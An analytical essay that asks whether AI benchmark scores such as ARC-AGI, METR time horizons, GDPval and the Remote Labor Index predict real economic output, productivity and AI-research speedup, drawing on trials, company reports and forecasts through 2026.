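François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) bases its definition of intelligence on a difference in how people and programs acquire skill. People who play chess well must have used general intelligence to learn it, because nobody is born knowing chess. A program's skill at chess doesn't imply general intelligence, because its developers can build in knowledge of the game or supply enormous amounts of practice.

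Chollet's limiting case is a lookup table that stores past situations and the right response to each. Given a new situation, it copies the response to the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game without being able to do anything else. In a real example, OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players of the game Dota 2, but within days of its public release, ordinary players had found strategies that reliably beat it.

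Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For reaching a given level of skill at one task, a simplified version of his measure is

efficiency = difficulty of generalizing to the task / (built-in knowledge + experience)

OpenAI Five needed about 40,000 times as much experience as a person with 10,000 hours of practice, so the person is far more intelligent on this measure even if the program wins.

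This is a strong objection to inferring general intelligence from a test score, but a weaker one to forecasting economic effects. Chollet accepts that performance is the right measure when the task itself is the goal, and employers mostly want tasks done. If companies could pay to train AI for one occupation after another, it could transform the economy even if it still learned inefficiently. That would depend on how much training for each skill costs, and on whether some work changes too often for AI to be trained in advance.

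### How the ARC tests have fared

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, to measure efficient learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and solving the puzzles takes only knowledge that young children have, such as the fact that objects persist.

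The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since released two harder versions. These are winning scores from its own competitions and an earlier one, as given in the Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| Test | Earlier winning score | Latest winning score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20% in 2020 | 53.5% in 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 24% in 2025 | 91% in 2026 |
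| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | None | 73% in 2026 |

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI models for an unusually long time. Language models grew enormously between 2019 and 2024 without doing well on it, and leading models improved only when companies trained them to reason step by step. The Foundation regards this improvement as evidence that the test has predictive power, because AI coding tools became widely useful soon afterward.

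ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with simple turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, and the score is based on how many moves the player needs compared with people. In March 2026, leading models scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The Foundation's standard test setup lets a model keep only the notes it selects to carry forward. A second setup, which uses a "provider adapter", also preserves the model's earlier reasoning.

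| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Other software around the model can matter just as much. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% with its own agent system. A competition entry described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) scored 76% on the public leaderboard, which Frieder credits to many complementary design choices rather than any single one. Some apparent progress in AI models may therefore be progress in the software people build around them. Employers will use whatever setup works best, though, so the higher scores are probably the better guide to what AI can do in practice.

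Developers also seem to have improved their models' ARC scores through mass practice, which the test was designed to make ineffective. A company can have a model invent ARC-like puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. The Foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions of ARC, deliberately or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used ARC's number code for colors, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

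Chollet, Knoop and colleagues wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* (January 2026) that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation remained science fiction. AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 100% within nine months, which makes it much harder to argue that AI cannot learn unfamiliar things quickly. The scores don't establish efficiency in Chollet's full sense, because they count moves but not the computation behind each move or prior training. The ARC Prize Foundation plans a fourth version of the test, about inventing new ideas, for early 2027.

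Some critics doubt that ARC ever measured general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that it may measure only skill at one type of puzzle. If so, neither the early low scores nor the later saturation is good evidence of whether AI models have broad ability.

### Construct validity and professional exams

Whether skill on a test carries over to other work is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues argue that no fixed dataset can measure a general ability such as "language understanding". They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that supposedly contains everything in the world, but has only an arbitrary assortment of rooms, including one just for carrots, and a door labeled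 "Everything Else" that leads outside.

Raji and colleagues argue that benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that are easy to collect instead of deriving them from a theory of the ability they want to measure. People then treat a high score as evidence about the whole ability. ImageNet's creators, for example, described it as an attempt to map "the entire world of objects", though it covered a finite selection of categories. Raji and colleagues also cite Kiri Wagstaff's complaint that many researchers had competed to classify irises and mushrooms, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology.

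Benchmark names add to the confusion. Mitchell points out that the name "General Language Understanding Evaluation" makes it natural to conclude that a system with a superhuman score understands language better than people do. But the system may have found statistical shortcuts to the right answers. The problem persisted in later benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which reviewed 445 articles on language-model tests, warns that weak links between tasks and the abilities they are meant to measure can lead to poorly supported scientific claims and misguided policy.

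The best reply is that a test can predict an ability without containing a fair sample of it. Psychologists often validate intelligence tests by checking whether scores predict things like success at school. By that standard, an arbitrary set of tasks is useful if its scores predict something people care about, which forecasters can check.

A test that predicts job performance well for people may not do so for AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this point in 2023, after OpenAI reported GPT-4's high scores on professional exams. Lawyers don't answer bar exam questions for a living. The exam helps predict how people will do the job because people who know the law well enough to pass usually also have ordinary abilities, such as following a client's story and remembering last week's meeting. It emphasizes subject knowledge, which language models are good at, and largely omits practical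 skills that are hard to test.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspected that some test questions were in GPT-4's training data. They cited an experiment in which it solved ten out of ten easy programming problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Newer questions can fix that problem, but an exam would still differ from a job, so they recommended studying professionals who use AI in their work.

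### Why scores rise together

A model's scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and on a test of simple computer use are strongly correlated with scores on coding and AI research benchmarks, perhaps because all of them reflect one underlying capability. This correlation is the main reason to think that progress on tests extends to untested tasks, since one might expect little correlation if each benchmark measured only skill at its own tasks.

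Chollet anticipated this argument with an analogy to physical fitness. People who run fast also tend to swim and climb well, so a set of sports tests would reveal a general fitness factor. But being fit in this sense would not help anyone survive on Venus. Similarly, a correlation among test scores applies to the kinds of task tested and is weak evidence of ability on very different tasks.

AI scores could also correlate without a shared ability behind them. Suppose a company trains each new model separately on mathematics, coding and computer use, and training in one area doesn't improve performance in the others. All three scores would still rise from year to year, and they would correlate almost perfectly. To show that a shared ability is responsible, researchers would need to find improvement on tasks that companies had not trained for.

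GPT-3 provided some evidence of that kind, and so do ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. A shared factor therefore seems likely, but abilities can still be very uneven. For example, METR found much longer time horizons for software than for operating a computer by sight.

### Checkable tasks

Benchmark designers need tasks they can score cheaply. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, observes that this favors well-defined, self-contained tasks with answers that are easy to verify. But in many workplaces, one task depends on another, goals change, and people may disagree about whether the finished work is good.

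Checkable tasks, whose success a program can verify quickly, are the easiest to train on. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones, which requires a reliable way to recognize success. Chollet and colleagues conclude that existing methods can reliably automate a type of task if the model has enough knowledge of the field and the task provides verifiable feedback. Benchmark designers need nearly the same kind of feedback to score models, so benchmarks probably overstate progress on work in general.

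METR's time horizons are an example. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the best models' horizons were between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics were public, and most tasks of about that length involved cybersecurity contests or machine learning, skills in which OpenAI was openly training its coding models. A company could therefore raise its model's horizon considerably if the model solved one or two more tasks. A commenter added that Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded at 75% of METR's tasks and OpenAI's o3 at 66%, yet Opus's estimated horizon was about three times as long.

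The post does not accuse companies of training these skills to do well on METR's chart, since they have commercial reasons to train them. This also partly answers the post's criticism, because if companies train the skills their customers want, the chart measures something valuable, though not general ability. METR staff also replied that the exponential trend doesn't depend on which curve they fit to the results. But one of the original study's authors agreed that the limited number and range of tasks were among the main reasons people overrate time horizons.

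Horizons kept growing on METR's newer tasks, which is evidence that companies had not merely trained on the old questions. But the newer tasks were also checkable, so AI's performance on checkable tasks could still have been pulling further ahead of its performance on other work, including test design, where it was still weak.

### From contest problems to open conjectures

Mathematics is the best evidence that skill on tests can carry over to other work. Contest problems take people hours and have known solutions, while research problems may take decades and may have no solution. A skeptic could reasonably have expected AI progress to stop somewhere between the two.

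AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 94% in September 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that by July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. Faisal lists OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. In November OpenAI also released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture.

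In one field, rising scores on narrow tests did come before a broad and important ability, which arrived sooner than almost any forecaster expected. Anyone who applied Dreyfus's warning to that field would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Mathematics is nonetheless unusually favorable to AI. A computer can often check whether a proof is valid, so companies can train AI systems on as many problems as they can generate. Researchers can also discard failed attempts, so a system that proves a famous conjecture once in a thousand tries has still proved it. That success rate would be unacceptable in surgery, where failed attempts harm patients.

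But it's possible to check a finished proof without knowing how to find one. A long proof requires choosing among approaches, abandoning bad ones and keeping track of partial results, and no program grades those decisions directly. Training on final answers must have improved those decisions anyway. The ARC Prize organizers think the proofs and ARC-AGI-3 draw on the same abilities, including planning, memory and exploration. OpenAI's experience partly supports this view. GPT-5.6 Sol at first did badly on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games despite its success in mathematics, but its score tripled when OpenAI let it retain its reasoning and condense long histories.

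The mathematics case is therefore strong evidence about other fields with fast and exact checks, such as much of software engineering. It is weaker evidence about teaching or running a company, where results can take years to appear and people disagree about what counts as success. Even in mathematics, some of what people value is hard to check. The AIAIAI.FYI news feed *Research* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao expects human–AI teams to work on thousands of problems at once but faults current AI proofs for lacking understanding.

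### Same scores, different dates

Two forecasters, Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, disagree mainly about how much weight to put on cases like mathematics. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had a median date for AGI of about 2031 at the time of their exchange. Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, had publicly argued that AGI was several decades away. According to Epoch AI, the crucial difference between them was how much they thought benchmarks reveal about progress toward AGI, not how fast they expected scores to rise.

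That can produce a gap of decades, as this invented example shows. Suppose two forecasters expect METR's horizon to keep doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours. They agree that the horizon on messy real-world work is currently ten times shorter, at 2.7 hours. Reaching a month of work (167 hours) from there takes about six doublings.

| Doubling time on real-world work | AI finishes month-long projects half the time |
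|---|---|
| 3.6 months, as on the tests | September 2028 |
| 2 years | Late 2038 |
| 3 years | Autumn 2044 |

The forecasters disagree mainly about whether skill at messy work grows along with skill at checkable tasks. The size of today's gap between the two matters much less, since a constant gap only delays the arrival of transformative AI.

People also disagree about how much automating AI research would speed up progress. Someone who shares the outlook of *AI 2027* can accept that AI will improve slowly at work that can't be checked and still expect an early date for transformative AI. Much of AI research is programming and experiments with measurable results, so AI might automate enough of it to speed up progress on everything else. Those who think the research depends heavily on judgment, or that the remaining skills require years of real-world data, expect a much smaller speedup.

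Some disagreements about dates are partly disagreements about future benchmark scores, and new scores can help settle that part. In the survey that Epoch AI analyzed, people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores than the others did. But the two forecasters in the example would draw the same line on METR's chart, so no new point on it could show which of them was right. They would need evidence from real work, such as measured changes in productivity.

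## Benchmark scores compared with paid work and economic output

METR tried to measure such a change in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 programmers who help maintain large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and improve). The programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years.

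The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, which took two hours on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they didn't have to use AI at all.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
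|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' own forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the measured increase in time was 2% to 39%. Earlier field studies had found that AI raised programmers' output by 14% to 51%, but they used measures such as lines of code, which AI can inflate by writing wordier code. Becker and colleagues avoided this by fixing the list of tasks before randomly assigning them.

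The result applies to experts working on code they knew very well, in projects with high standards. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. They did not conclude that AI was useless to other programmers, or that later models would fail to help the experts they studied.

### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. These results correspond to uplifts of about 1.2 (1/0.82) and 1.04 (1/0.96). Both confidence intervals include zero effect and extend to 9% more time.

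METR thinks the true uplift was probably higher. Some programmers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

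A few missing tasks like that can make a large difference. Suppose they make up a tenth of a programmer's work, measured by the time it would take without AI. If AI saves 90% of the time on those tasks and 18% on everything else, total time falls to 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 75% of what it would be without AI. The uplift is then 1.34, while the trial would show 1.22.

Some participants also did other work while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this kind of trial as now unreliable. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound on uplift in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

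It is hard to tell from the trial how much higher the true figure is. In the first trial, programmers misjudged AI's effect by 39 percentage points, so their later reluctance to work without it is only weak evidence that it saved them a lot of time.

### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

The quality of AI's code may explain part of the original slowdown. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone on 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial. The tasks had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average, and the model's time-horizon curve predicts a success rate of about 41% at that length. Claude's code passed the maintainers' automatic tests 38% of the time, close to that prediction.

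METR's researchers then read 15 of the attempts and found none that a maintainer could have accepted unchanged. Four had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had problems with documentation or formatting. METR estimated that fixing code that had passed would take 26 minutes on average, a third of the time a maintainer had taken to do the whole task.

Across all 15 attempts, the estimated repair time averaged 42 minutes, which is still less than 1.3 hours. This suggests that starting from even flawed code should have saved programmers time. But the estimates were very rough, and they covered only the repairs, not the time programmers spend writing instructions, waiting for the AI and working out what it has done.

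METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with four maintainers as judges. They reviewed 296 pieces of AI-written code for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software repairs, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers approved 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided the AI approval rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI code that passed the benchmark's tests.

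AI's adjusted approval rate also rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than its test score. METR considers this weak evidence, because the difference shrank to 4.1 points and was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release. The gap in percentage points can also widen without maintainers becoming more likely to reject code that passes the tests. If they always accepted half of that code, for example, approvals would rise half as fast as test scores.

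The AI systems had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after a maintainer's comments. METR therefore does not treat the rejections as a limit on what AI can do. Better instructions might prevent many of them, but until then someone has to find the problems in the code.

### GDPval

Programming is a small part of paid work, and OpenAI built a benchmark called GDPval to cover a wider range of jobs. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US output. They then chose 44 occupations from these sectors, each with high total wages and at least 60% digital work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

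Other professionals from the same occupation then compare the AI's work with a human expert's, without being told which is which. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score in the original study, at 47.6%. By April 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

Later scores are harder to interpret. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) replaced the win-or-tie rate with Elo ratings from GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, explain that GDPval-AA used an AI judge to compare models only with one another, not with human work. The rating of 1,866 that put Claude Opus 5.5 first on a later Artificial Analysis list therefore can't be converted into how often the model matches professionals.

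The ratings don't always rise with general ability either. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA, despite beating it on most other tests. Under the Elo formula, Astra would win about 44% of comparisons with Sol. Astra took about half as many steps per task as Sol, so it may have scored lower because it did less work on each one.

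### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) from finished freelance projects instead of writing new tasks. They bought past work from freelancers, mostly through the platform Upwork, together with the client's instructions and files. After removing projects they could not evaluate fairly, such as those that required talking to the client, they had 240. The average project had taken 29 hours and cost $633.

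Reviewers compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the job they paid for. The best AI system completed 2.5% of projects to that standard in 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
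| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote them for the test | Mostly past freelance jobs |
| Typical product | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | 3D models, video, audio and graphics |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| GPT-5.5's score | 84.9% | 6.3% |

GPT-5.5's scores show that the difference comes from the tests and not just from the choice of model. Brand and Burnham attribute the Remote Labor Index's low scores partly to its longer projects. But the Center for AI Safety found that success on the index does not fall as projects take humans longer. The models still cannot transcribe a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly, but AI can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

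The type of work probably matters more. Many freelance projects require specialist design software, and AI is still weak at using graphical programs. For one architecture job, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. GDPval's tasks mostly call for research and writing, which suit language models much better.

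The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models, but it then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the score human judges gave it. The AI judge couldn't reliably open and inspect the files, the same weakness that made the models fail.

Scores on the two tests are far apart but have risen at a similar pace. Measured in odds, the best GDPval score rose about sixfold in roughly seven months, and the best Remote Labor Index score rose about sevenfold in eight or nine months. If the best score on the index kept rising at that pace, it would reach 50% in early 2027 and 85% in the second half of that year.

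Those dates depend on only two scores, and part of the increase came from better testing conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first models had one hour per project and little useful software, while the latest had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticized their drafts. Brand and Burnham also doubt that high scores on either test would mean AI could take over whole jobs, because the instructions are complete and don't change partway through a project.

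### What revenue captures

AI companies' revenue is a useful proxy for economic value because customers, rather than benchmark designers, choose the work, including messy tasks, and can stop paying if the AI doesn't help. This is one reason the AI Futures Project added revenue to its timeline model. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue passed $100 billion a year in July 2026, which is a lot for two young companies but less than 0.1% of world output.

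Revenue can fall while customers get more from AI. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30 per million output tokens in July and $20 by September. A customer who bought the same amount of text would have paid a third less for the same benefit. Revenue also leaves out any value users get beyond the price they pay, including all the value they get from free versions.

Revenue can also overstate the benefit. A start-up can spend its investors' money on AI for years without making anything that covers the cost, and each payment still counts as the AI company's revenue. Customers can also misjudge how much AI helps them. The programmers in METR's first trial thought AI was saving them a fifth of their time when it was actually slowing them down, and they might well have paid for it.

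### Output and productivity

AI can raise economic output through the money companies spend to build it and through workers producing more by using it. So far, the effect of the spending is easier to see. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centers had added less than 1% to US output, even counting the effects of the accompanying stock market boom.

The effect on US output is small for such a large investment boom because most of the money is spent on imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data center and $70 million of that buys foreign equipment, only $30 million counts toward US output. This kind of growth is also not evidence that AI is useful, because construction would add to output even if the finished data centers stood empty.

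Higher productivity, meaning more output per hour of work, would be better evidence. Todd had found no large effect on output by October 2026, and a simple calculation suggests why productivity gains would be hard to detect. Todd reported that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. If it cut the time for those tasks by a quarter, total working time would fall by about 1.4%. Spread over two or three years, a gain that size could easily be hidden by other changes in productivity.

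### Three explanations for the gap

Benchmark scores have risen enormously with little visible effect on economic output. One possible reason is that the tests overstate how useful AI is. METR's code reviews support this, as does the difference between GPT-5.5's two scores. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because human judges and paying customers have both preferred newer models.

Adoption also takes time. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because companies had to change their procedures and governments had to change their rules. They therefore regard economic statistics as lagging indicators. AI assists with such a small share of work that slow adoption alone could account for most of the missing output. But it can't explain why programmers in METR's first trial, who already had the tools, were slower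 when they could use them.

The third possibility is that AI speeds up part of a job and the rest becomes the bottleneck. Suppose a task takes seven hours by hand, as in GDPval. A worker has AI try it first, spends an hour checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result is unacceptable. If the chance of acceptable work is w,

expected hours = 1 + 7 × (1 − w)

| Chance that AI's work is acceptable | Expected hours | Speedup |
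|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 0.9 |
| 25% | 6.3 | 1.1 |
| 48% | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 85% | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 7.0 |

If the AI's success rate is below about 14%, using it wastes time. Even with perfect AI, the worker can do these tasks at most 7 times faster, unless they check the output faster or stop checking it. A worker who spends only half the week on such tasks would finish the whole week's work less than twice as fast.

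Anthropic reported that its staff, who use AI heavily, were adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) points out that their research output didn't necessarily grow as much, because coding is only part of the job. He still estimates that AI coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

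These explanations lead to different forecasts. If adoption is slow, the economic effects of today's AI are still to come, and a forecaster can add a delay to the benchmark date. If bottlenecks are the problem, output may rise only modestly until AI can also do the planning and checking. If the tests mislead, the benchmark date itself is wrong. Better evidence could help tell them apart:

| Evidence | Tests mislead | Slow adoption | Bottlenecks |
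|---|---|---|---|
| Clients judge AI's work without knowing its source | They reject much of it | They accept most of it | They accept most of it |
| Workers who already use AI heavily | Finish little more than before | Finish much more | Do some tasks much faster but finish only a little more |
| More companies adopt the same models | Output barely changes | Output rises with adoption | Output rises a little, then levels off |

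Researchers have good evidence only for the first row, and the results differ by type of work. Clients would reject most of AI's freelance design projects, while professionals usually rate its office documents as at least equal to an expert's. For the second row, researchers could give AI to some teams and not others for several months, then count the finished projects that customers accept. Counting projects would avoid the problem of timing people who run several agents at once. But METR's experience suggests it would be hard to find teams willing to go without AI for that long.

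## Benchmark scores compared with AI research and hacking ability

AI companies' researchers are among the heaviest users of AI. Forecasters care about their productivity because if AI helps them build better AI, the better AI can then help them more. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automating AI research could produce in months the progress that would take many years at the current rate. The first company or country to do this might end up with AI years ahead of its rivals'.

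Hacking affects the balance of power more directly than AI research does. Armed forces, banks and power grids depend on software with undiscovered flaws, so a state whose AI exploits flaws faster than defenders repair them could spy on its rivals or shut down their services. AI research and hacking ability are both strategically decisive in the sense that a lead in either could threaten national security even while AI has little visible effect on economic output.

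### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes how the company's research staff use coding agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. The second figure measures only running time, though Fortune (2026) reported it as more than three days of research output. A researcher who runs four agents for a little over six hours each reaches it even if none produces anything useful.

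Counts of code and experiments have a similar problem. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Success rates are more informative. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, leaving out cases with an uncertain outcome, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report followed in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents finished without human help:

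| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work affected agents' success even more than its length did. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These percentages cover only the tasks researchers chose to delegate, and that choice can change. Suppose researchers delegated 100 tasks in March and agents finished 23. If the researchers then learned to recognize 50 hopeless tasks and kept those for themselves, the success rate would rise to 46% with no improvement in AI. Suppose instead they delegated the original 100 tasks plus 100 harder ones, and agents finished 70 of the original tasks and 22 of the harder ones. The overall rate would again be 46%, although success on the original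 tasks had roughly tripled.

The second case is probably closer to what happened, because OpenAI found that its staff were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time. Either way, 46% is not the share of AI research that AI can do. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report needed at least one human intervention.

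Researchers have begun to test open-ended research directly. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from August 2026, describes an experiment in which agents received the main questions of two unpublished AI papers and thousands of dollars of credits to investigate them. The agents fell short. Two papers are a small sample, but the task is closer to a researcher's whole job than finding out why a program crashed.

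### Naam's ratios

Ramez Naam used the companies' internal data to check forecasts based on METR's time horizons. He converted a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the time horizon METR would be expected to measure, then divided that by the length of task at which the company's own staff get an 80% success rate. The staff figures come from OpenAI's November report and Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon.

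| Projected 80% horizon | Times OpenAI's internal figure | Times Google's internal figure |
|---|---|---|
| From the index value of the company's own model | 33 | 41 |
| From the original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| From the best models' index trend on September 1 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the last two ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The first row therefore compares these horizons with projections of just over six hours.

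One of the three objections Naam lists is that the index may not be the best starting point. The conversion adds error, but METR's direct measurements give a similar answer. Its November results imply an 80% horizon of roughly 5.4 hours, or 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could affect the table's last row, which compares the best model from any company with work at OpenAI or Google. It doesn't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare a company's model with that company's own experience. But Naam had almost no data from Anthropic, so Anthropic's staff might be getting much better results.

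The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Benchmark designers try to remove tasks that nobody can do, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix something that cannot be fixed. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed at 89% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall, which raises the required odds from 4:1 to 8:1. If success falls with task length as slowly as it did in OpenAI's October data, the measured horizon is nearly three times too short, and correcting it would lower the ratio from 33 to about 12. If 20% of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80%.

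The two companies and METR may also base their task times on different kinds of people. METR's task lengths reflect the time a newcomer to the code needs, which can be many times what someone familiar with it needs. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the code, this difference explains a large part of the gap.

Naam's other claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This matters more, since a constant gap only delays a forecast. The published success rates allow a rough check. Treating the two groups of tasks as three and six hours long, and drawing METR's logistic curve through them, gives these horizons:

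| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2.4 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 19 months |

The same four percentages support both sides. At 50% success, OpenAI's agents improved almost as fast as METR's trend, and at 80% they hardly improved at all. The 80% result is less reliable because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data, and because impossible requests affect it more. It also fits Naam's account, and he is right that reliability matters when nobody checks the work. But researchers usually do check it, and they lose little by discarding a failed attempt, so the 50% horizon is probably the better guide to how much AI speeds up research.

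### METR's assessment of Anthropic

OpenAI's figures describe tasks, and completing tasks faster does not necessarily mean faster progress, which METR tried to measure at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

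The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few scores link these benchmarks to the public ones, so the internal and public index values are not comparable. To detect acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the index, one before a chosen date and one after, and divides the second slope by the first.

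METR found that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Speedup |
|---|---|
| METR's main result | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other analysis choices, including assumptions about benchmark difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR suggests two explanations for the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make some of the apparent acceleration a measurement error. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. All the ratios are valid only if equal steps on the index represent equal gains in ability.

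Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Later internal models don't fit that pattern, and including the newest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

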